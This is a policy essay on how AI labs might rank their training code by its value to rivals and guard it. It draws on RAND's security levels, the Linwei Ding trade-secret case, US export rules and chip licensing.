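where t is the time the rival needs to put the portable code to work on its other chips. For a rival with only Nvidia chips, the right-hand side is 1, so the larger gain wins. For the renter it is about 1.2, so a kernel library would have to add at least 37 percent to outrank post-training code that adds 30. A private advance as useful as FlashAttention might do that. For the company with mostly Ascends the figure is about 4.7, and the kernels would have to add 140 percent.

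A lab should protect its Nvidia code first when the rival has mostly Nvidia chips of the right generation and the lab's kernels are far better than public ones, or when the lab's portable ideas will soon become public. It should protect its portable code first when the rival has many non-Nvidia chips, when the lab can't tell who the rival is, or when most of the lab's lead comes from its training recipe.

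A lab with a limited budget might reasonably protect its Nvidia kernels before its post-training code, even though the post-training code is worth more to a thief, because stricter security may reduce the risk of kernel theft more. A kernel library is large, so a thief has to copy files, and the lab can watch for that. A post-training setting worth millions may fit in a sentence, which a thief could remember without copying anything. Suppose stricter security lowers the chance of theft from 40 to 10 percent for the kernels, but only from 40 to 30 percent for the post-training code. For the renter, protecting the kernels then prevents an expected loss of 64 unit-months, against 35 for the post-training code.

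Both rules underrate the non-Nvidia backends. The portable rule ranks them low because they are hardware-specific, and the Nvidia rule leaves them out because they are for other chips. But a rival cut off from Nvidia can only improve other chips, and from these backends it can learn where a large training codebase makes hidden assumptions about Nvidia hardware, what broke when engineers removed those assumptions, and how they recovered the lost speed.

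In the example, the backends still rank second to the post-training code. They would rank first for a cut-off rival if they added about 40 percent on its chips, but that is plausible only for code written for those chips. An American lab has little reason to write code for Ascend chips. A Chinese rival would need to adapt the lab's TPU code, and couldn't easily buy TPUs to run it unchanged because the export rules rate chips by speed, not maker.

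The backends can also make other stolen code more useful. A thief with both the Nvidia kernels and the backends has the same operations written for two kinds of chip, which is a good guide to writing them for a third. If this let the company with mostly Ascends recover half of the kernels' 20 percent tuning gain, it would gain another 72 unit-months. The two codebases would then score 245 together, while adding their separate scores gives only 173. The lab should therefore avoid giving the same people access to both.

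### RAND's five security levels

A ranking doesn't specify how much protection the top codebase needs. For that, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
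| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee's own access |
| ISL4 | Leading state intelligence services on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| ISL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are based on 20 experts' ratings of how feasible each attack was, not on tests of real labs, so a lab that meets ISL3 can't be sure of stopping an insider. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about whether the security at the higher levels was worth the lost productivity.

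Compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that nobody has access to all of them, is the main idea behind the framework. ISL1 has none, and any employee who logs in may be able to read any secret. The requirements then grow:

- At **ISL2**, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. This depends on managers and habit more than on software.
- At **ISL3**, the lab writes down its compartments and gives each a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own nondisclosure agreement. Software enforces the lists and records whatever crosses between compartments.
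- At **ISL4**, each compartment has its own encryption keys. The operating system tracks copies of secret files and blocks them from leaving, and independent testers try to break through each boundary.

ISL5 goes on to separate the buildings, staff and suppliers of the most sensitive compartments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects a secret, unusually efficient training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the recipe team's leader sends the researcher a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve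 the transfer. The researcher's copy carries a mark that would identify its source if it leaked, and anything the researcher writes from it is under the same restrictions.

The burden on staff rises just as steeply. ISL3 bans personal devices for AI research and restricts copying and screenshots. ISL4 adds limits on travel and remote work, and it bars AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. Losing those assistants would seriously hurt engineers who depend on them, but an assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

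### One insight in several places

RAND's researchers object to matching particular controls to particular types of insight. A training recipe exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories. If a lab classified it as code and secured only the repository, the recipe could still leak through a stolen document or a careless conversation.

This objection is stronger against ranking repositories than against ranking the insights in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves expect labs to judge how sensitive each insight is and pick a level of protection to match. A lab can therefore use the ranking to choose the level, then apply it everywhere the insight exists. For the post-training code, that includes the training logs, the slides that explain them, the chat channel where researchers discuss failed runs, and the researchers themselves.

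Which controls help most still depends somewhat on a codebase's size. Few people could memorize a tuned kernel library, so limits on copying files protect most of its hardware-specific value. They do little to protect its main idea, which an engineer could explain in a short conversation. Almost all the value of a learning-rate schedule is in the idea, so protecting it depends mostly on limiting how many people know it.

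The invented lab might put its post-training methods, settings and logs at ISL4 if it expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal them. It could keep that compartment small by leaving out the ordinary code around them. The kernels, cluster code and backends could be in separate compartments at ISL3, since each ranks second for at least one rival in some scenario. The framework could stay at ISL2, but the lab would be accepting a real risk from determined insiders, whom ISL2 isn't meant to stop. The lab would also need to keep copies of the ISL4 settings out of the framework.

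The kernels and the framework will be the hardest codebases to keep in separate compartments, because their engineers work together every day. The lab may have to give a few people access to both and monitor their access more closely.

### What Linwei Ding took

The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, allows a check on this reasoning because court records list what was stolen. Prosecutors described seven categories in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025):

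| Subject | Categories of material |
|---|---|
| TPUs | Instruction sets and internal specifications for the chip; documents on the design and operation of TPU systems; design documents for the software that manages them |
| GPUs | Documents on the design and operation of Google's GPU systems; design documents for the software that connects the GPUs and assigns their work |
| Network cards | Specifications for a custom chip that moves data quickly between machines; design documents for its software |

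Most of the software material consists of design documents that correspond to the invented lab's cluster code. None of the descriptions mentions source code, and the list includes no training recipe or post-training method.

Ding copied text from internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google had software that logged data transfers, but the company discovered these uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up.

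The government told the court that Ding had transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, but the U.S. Department of Justice put the figure at more than 2,000 pages after the verdict. The smaller figure may cover only the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that there were 105 of these.

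Two Chinese start-ups stood to benefit. Rongshu, which offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, planned software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. Ding's own company, Zhisuan, planned a system for managing large clusters. Ding sent Zhisuan's chat group a company document describing a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and then develop one suited to China's conditions. Prosecutors didn't specify in the indictment which chips either company had, so we can't tell from it whether the companies' hardware matched the stolen material.

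A Chinese start-up could probably have matched only part of Google's hardware. It could have found GPUs similar to those Google bought from another company, but it could not have bought Google's TPUs, so TPU instruction sets were useless to it for running programs. The instruction sets could still have helped somebody design a chip. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, trial evidence showed that Ding intended to work on custom machine-learning chips with entities controlled by the Chinese government. Prosecutors also argued that the files would let him skip much of the design work for an AI supercomputer. The lock-in claim leaves out this use of hardware-specific information, which can be valuable to a rival that wants to build the hardware.

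In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven economic espionage counts on which he had been convicted, because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that he formed that intention between September and December 2023, months after he took the files. The judge let the seven theft convictions stand, though he called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

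On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

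### What the case changes in the ranking

The invented lab's scores would not have predicted this theft, because its cluster code never ranks first. One reason for the mismatch is that Ding took what he had access to. His job was to develop software for Google's AI data centers, and he was authorized to see information about their hardware. An insider's access may therefore predict what is stolen better than the material's value to a rival does. A lab should list who can read each codebase beside its score, and look most closely at valuable codebases that many people can read.

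Zhisuan's business is another reason. The score measures how much more training a rival could do, but Zhisuan wanted to build a system for other people's training, so cluster code would be its product. The lab needs to consider both how many chips each rival has and what it would make with the code.

The case also supports RAND's objection. Google could have locked every source file and still lost all seven categories, because Ding copied text from documents. ISL3's limits on copying and monitoring of unusual behavior address this kind of theft directly, although nobody can know whether they would have stopped Ding.

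Prosecutors and defense lawyers disputed at the trial how well Google had compartmentalized the material. Prosecutors said that only employees whose jobs related to the trade secrets could see them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government. They made this argument because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Compartmentalizing code can therefore help a lab meet that legal requirement as well as limit access.

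The case offers little evidence about how much stolen material helps a rival. The defense said that Ding never used, transferred or sold the files, and Google caught him before Zhisuan had made much progress. It is also a single case, and more skillful thieves, who are less likely to be caught, may choose differently. Neither of the incidents reported at OpenAI and Mistral in 2026 shows which code a rival would choose to steal.

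### How a ranking goes wrong

A codebase's protection level should reflect the loosest chip supply that is plausible during its shelf life, because a thief can keep stolen code until the chips to run it are available. In the example, the kernels are almost useless to a renter that has lost its Nvidia chips. But if the company copies them now and finds a new provider within the year, they become useful again, and the lab can't take them back. The lab should therefore respond to the tighter scenario by raising the protection of the backends, without treating lock-in as a security measure and lowering the protection of the kernels.

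Another mistake is to average the rivals into one ranking, which can hide a codebase's importance to one of them. With equal weights and current supply, the invented lab's backends average 58 and come last, although they rank second for the company with mostly Ascends. The team can keep a separate list for each rival and protect each codebase according to its highest place on any list, giving less attention to rivals it considers unlikely to steal code.

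Teams may also rank repositories but forget the logs and settings, which often sit outside the main codebase in experiment trackers, spreadsheets and chat. A log of failed runs contains no code, but a rival can use it to skip expensive experiments without having to port anything. In the invented lab, moving the settings and logs to an unprotected folder could remove most of the benefit of guarding the post-training code.

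Finally, a lab may rank its code once and never return to it. Porting times have fallen quickly, and the supply of rented chips could change within weeks. Certain events should prompt the team to update particular estimates:

| Event | What to update |
|---|---|
| A new export rule or license decision, or a provider dropping Chinese customers | The rival's Nvidia chips |
| A rival training a large model on Chinese chips | Its other chips and its porting time |
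| Somebody publishing a similar kernel or method | The codebase's gain, perhaps to zero |
| An AI agent moving a test module to another chip much faster than before | Porting time for all the codebases |
| The lab adopting a new chip generation or another maker's chips | Hardware-specific gains, and the list of backends |
| A theft, or the departure of somebody who knew several compartments | What rivals may already know, and who has access |

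Two of these events have approximate dates. The licensing deadline for data centers with large Chinese customers falls in February 2027, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Ascends the same year. If many providers fail to get licenses, the backends become more important. If DeepSeek succeeds, porting times for other Chinese labs will probably fall too, especially if it publishes the code.

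Between such events, a review every three months seems reasonable, since a well-prepared rival could realistically port the code in one to three months. The agent test is the easiest part to repeat. The team can keep one kernel, one communication routine and one piece of framework code as fixed samples, have the newest agent port them to a second type of chip, and record the hours, the cost and how fast the ported code runs. An agent that runs on the lab's own systems is safest, because the test would otherwise send some of the lab's most valuable code to another company.

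## Government decisions on chips and code

A lab can reassess its code when a rival's chip supply changes, but it has little influence over that supply. The American government has much more through its export licenses, and it could also restrict who may see training code or help labs guard it. Officials have mostly made these decisions separately, although each affects the others.

### Whether export law covers training code

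The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, apply to software and technology as well as physical goods. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which exporters may need a license to send abroad.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads a lab's source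 code in San Francisco, the lab has exported it to India.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a lab can release code by letting somebody inspect it or by passing it on in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the compiled form that a chip runs. For training code, the definitions work out roughly like this:

| What the lab does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends source code or compiled kernels to an office abroad | Yes |
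| Lets a foreign engineer in California read the source code | Yes, a deemed export |
| Gives the same engineer only compiled kernels | No |
| Explains a training method to the engineer over lunch | Yes, if the method counts as technology |
| Publishes the code for anyone to download and share | No |

An export needs a license only if some rule requires one for that item, destination, recipient or use.

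Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published code because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research. To count as published, code must be available to the public without limits on sharing it further. FlashAttention and Nvidia's Megatron-LM should meet that test, so a Chinese lab can download them freely.

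The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. It exempted weights that developers had published. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but formally repealed it only in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Between those dates, Congress's audit office, the GAO, ruled in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that BIS should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. The repeal changed little for training code, because entry 4E091 covered weights.

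Proprietary training code therefore seems to have no entry of its own. The controls on advanced chips also cover related software and technology, but a lab's CUDA kernels are not information for designing or making a chip. The chip specifications that Linwei Ding took from Google would more likely be covered. Training recipes are even harder to cover, because information counts as technology only in relation to another item. A learning-rate schedule helps develop a model, so BIS would probably have to control the model before it could control the schedule.

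BIS can still restrict unlisted code case by case. It can require a license for exports to a particular foreign company, or notify an American company by letter that it needs one. Mayer Brown notes that BIS may send such a letter about any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations from the Mythos 5 requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

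Harvard Law Review doubts that access to a model is a "release", since users never see its weights, architecture or source code. That doubt wouldn't apply to a letter about training code, because an engineer who opens the repository sees the source code. The government would still have to explain the military-intelligence risk, and a worldwide ban on access would be as hard to justify for code as for models.

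Export controls on training code would do little to prevent theft, because thieves wouldn't apply for licenses. The controls could give prosecutors another charge, since anyone who uses a password to release controlled technology needs the same authorization as an exporter. They would affect the labs more, which would have to get licenses for some of their foreign engineers and keep anyone else without clearance away from the code. Just Security recommends technology control plans for a similar problem, foreign employees' use of powerful internal models. These plans, which universities and defense contractors already use, combine access logs, staff screening, physical security and audits.

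Listing training code could push careless labs to improve their security. But BIS would have to define that code precisely enough to distinguish a valuable training recipe from ordinary Python, and a lab could escape the control by publishing its code. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the exemption for published weights gave developers abroad a reason to release their models openly. An exemption for published code might similarly encourage them to release their code. A letter covering one lab's most sensitive code, and exempting its current staff from the start, would probably do less damage than a general listing.

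### Whether chip licenses should take account of code

The policy on Nvidia's H200 shows how a decision about chips can change the value of code. Code that an American lab tuned for H100s should run well on the H200, which is also a Hopper chip, is as fast as the H100, and has the full NVLink bandwidth that the H800 lacks.

By the end of 2025 Chinese companies had legally bought Hopper chips equal to about 340,000 H100s. IST cites an estimate that the new policy would let them buy almost a million H200s. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports that Beijing's first approvals could bring in more than 400,000. Only about 40,000 seem to have arrived. The table assumes that stolen kernels would make every Hopper chip 20 percent faster:

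| H200s sold to China | Legally bought Hopper stock, in H100e | Gain from stolen kernels, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 68,000 |
| 40,000 | 380,000 | 76,000 |
| 400,000 | 740,000 | 148,000 |
| 1 million | 1,340,000 | 268,000 |

The gains in the last column are upper limits, because no single thief would control the whole stock and the slower H20s would benefit less. Smuggled and rented Hoppers would add to the stock in every row.

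Selling a million H200s would add a million H100e directly and up to 200,000 more through stolen kernels. The risk of kernel theft is therefore a secondary reason to refuse the sale, but a better reason to check how labs guard their Hopper code before the chips arrive, since a check costs very little compared with a sale of that size.

Labs could easily overlook this code just as it became more useful to Chinese companies. IST notes that American data centers are retiring their H200s, so engineers may regard Hopper kernels as out of date and leave them in archives that many employees can read.

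BIS couldn't make better code security a condition of Nvidia's license, because Nvidia doesn't control other companies' repositories. It could start a review instead:

1. Before approving a large sale, BIS tells the leading labs which chip it covers and how many the buyers may receive.
2. Each lab finds its code for that chip generation, including old branches, design documents and tuning logs.
3. The lab recalculates what a theft would be worth with the new chips and tightens access where necessary.
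4. A lab that needs more time tells BIS, which can delay shipments or approve them in stages.

The review should also cover portable code. A post-training method that gets 30 percent more work out of any chip would add the equivalent of 300,000 H100s on the same million H200s, more than the kernels would.

Supporters of licensed sales can reply that these sales, unlike smuggling, bring the government information and money. Applicants must identify their customers and expected remote users, and routing the H200s through an American testing laboratory lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. It could spend some of that revenue on security at AI labs.

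License records would also be useful to labs, which have to guess how many Nvidia chips a likely thief can use. The records could replace part of that guess with a count. If licensed H200s replaced smuggled Hoppers one for one, the government would learn more and the value of stolen Hopper code wouldn't rise.

This reply is weaker once the chips are in China. IST warns that buyers can redirect them, use shell companies to hide who they are, or obscure whether the work is civilian or military, and that American officials have little power to check. Nvidia's location-verification software seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so it wouldn't help with H200s. Knowing a chip's exact location also wouldn't reveal whose code is running on it.

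IST expects that Chinese companies might also rent less computing power from American providers if they have more licensed H200s at home, because owning chips can be cheaper and safer from policy changes. A provider can cut off a customer it catches with stolen code, but nobody can recall a chip after it is sold. Licensed sales therefore make the most sense when they replace smuggled chips and the least when they replace rented ones.

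### Measures that come close

No American bill, order or agency program from 2026 appears to tie chip controls to the security of labs' training code. The closest precedent is the repealed AI Diffusion Rule. According to CSIS, the rule let approved companies deploy large numbers of chips abroad if they met 19 requirements, including staff vetting and strict cybersecurity for model weights. The cybersecurity requirements limited how fast anyone could read the weights and which interfaces could reach them.

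The House Select Committee's 2026 report puts chips and stolen AI capabilities in one package, but gives each its own remedies. The bills it supports on chips and chipmaking include these:

- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would require licenses for advanced chips going to countries of concern.
- The **SCALE Act** would base export limits on what China can make itself.
- The **Remote Access Security Act** would give BIS clear authority over rented computing power.
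- The **Chip Security Act** would require exported chips to have features that help detect smuggling.

The committee recommends criminal referrals and possible export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to counter distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs. It also wants to fund a center where AI companies can share information about threats. None of its recommendations would make a chip license depend on how well American labs protect their code.

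The executive branch has also treated chips and code separately. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a voluntary review of advanced models, according to Just Security. When BIS announced its remote-access rule that November, it said the aim was to protect chips and computing power and didn't mention lab security.

BIS could connect them through that rule's exemption for American companies that receive advanced chips in Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters have to report these transactions. An American lab that trains in Malaysia has to put at least some of its code on machines there. BIS could limit the exemption to companies that encrypt their training code, log access to it and restrict which local staff can reach it. This would be easier to enforce than a condition on sales to China, because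 the company receiving the chips would also own the code and be subject to American law.

### Where public help should go first

Labs can reach RAND's lower security levels on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that the two highest, ISL4 and ISL5, might require government help. Labs can't easily run government-standard background checks, and the isolated, shielded buildings that ISL5 requires may take years to build and accredit. The RAND team advises labs that might need such protection to start planning now.

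In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) makes the case for helping labs protect more than model weights. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She testified in April, soon after American labs accused Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns. She called distillation a real problem but warned that measures aimed only at it could divert effort from worse threats. She urged Congress to protect the full range of AI secrets: models, algorithmic secrets, training data and hardware designs.

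Toner gave recent examples of thefts other than distillation. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. Toner also said that a stolen chip design is of limited use to anyone without access to an advanced factory, and TSMC runs most of those. Under the lock-in claim, stolen kernels are likewise of limited use without the right chips.

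That comparison suggests spending public money first on protecting secrets that need no particular hardware, because chip controls protect those least. Labs also struggle to protect such secrets alone. Toner points out that researchers often remember them when they move to new employers. The experts RAND consulted rated human intelligence operations, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

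But money spent protecting portable secrets may prevent fewer thefts, because a lab can't track what its employees remember. Toner also notes that experts widely consider the weights of leading models the top priority for protection, because a thief can use them without training anything. The government also doesn't know which secrets are portable. To find out, officials would need labs to describe them, which would create another copy to guard.

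The best first step is probably to protect people with access to portable secrets, through help that starts working quickly. Toner recommends several such measures. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already run small voluntary programs with AI companies, and Toner wants the government to expand them. Faster security clearances would let lab employees see intelligence about who is targeting them. The Justice Department could confirm that labs may cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

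Toner also asks Congress to consider clarifying whether state employment laws prevent labs from vetting and monitoring staff with access to the most sensitive secrets. Toner warns against turning this into a campaign against immigrants, because American AI depends heavily on foreign researchers. A lab that drove them away might lose more knowledge than a spy could steal.

Shielded buildings are a harder choice. RAND's experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical security essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether it was worth the cost. A building that takes three years to finish can't protect a method that rivals will discover within a year, but it could protect later methods. The government might therefore pay for planning now and commit to construction only if labs' secrets start to last longer or attacks get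 worse.

### What secrecy costs

Helping labs keep secrets could also slow research elsewhere. At ISL4 a lab reviews its researchers' publications and restricts their travel, so other scientists learn less from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should share, and say the wider effects of spreading them are highly contested.

One of the RAND team's examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates the dilemma. The technique uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. The team writes that anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made every later model more useful and better aligned with its users' wishes. Because researchers published it, developers everywhere could do the same, including those who wanted to make models safer.

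A government could reasonably support strict secrecy for methods that mainly make training cheaper, and encourage labs to publish methods that mainly make models safer. For the many methods that do both, a lab could share the technique with outside safety researchers under a confidentiality agreement, though each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.

Toner argues that labs must not use trade secrets as an excuse to hide risks. The public or the government needs to know how dangerous a model proved in tests, what goals its developer trained it to pursue, why the developer considers its precautions sufficient, and how far AI has automated the lab's own research. Labs can disclose most of this without revealing their training recipes. They can give the more sensitive details to officials through secure channels, or to auditors who work inside the company under a nondisclosure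 agreement. A government that pays for a lab's vetting or secure buildings could require these disclosures in return, along with protection for employees who report dangers.
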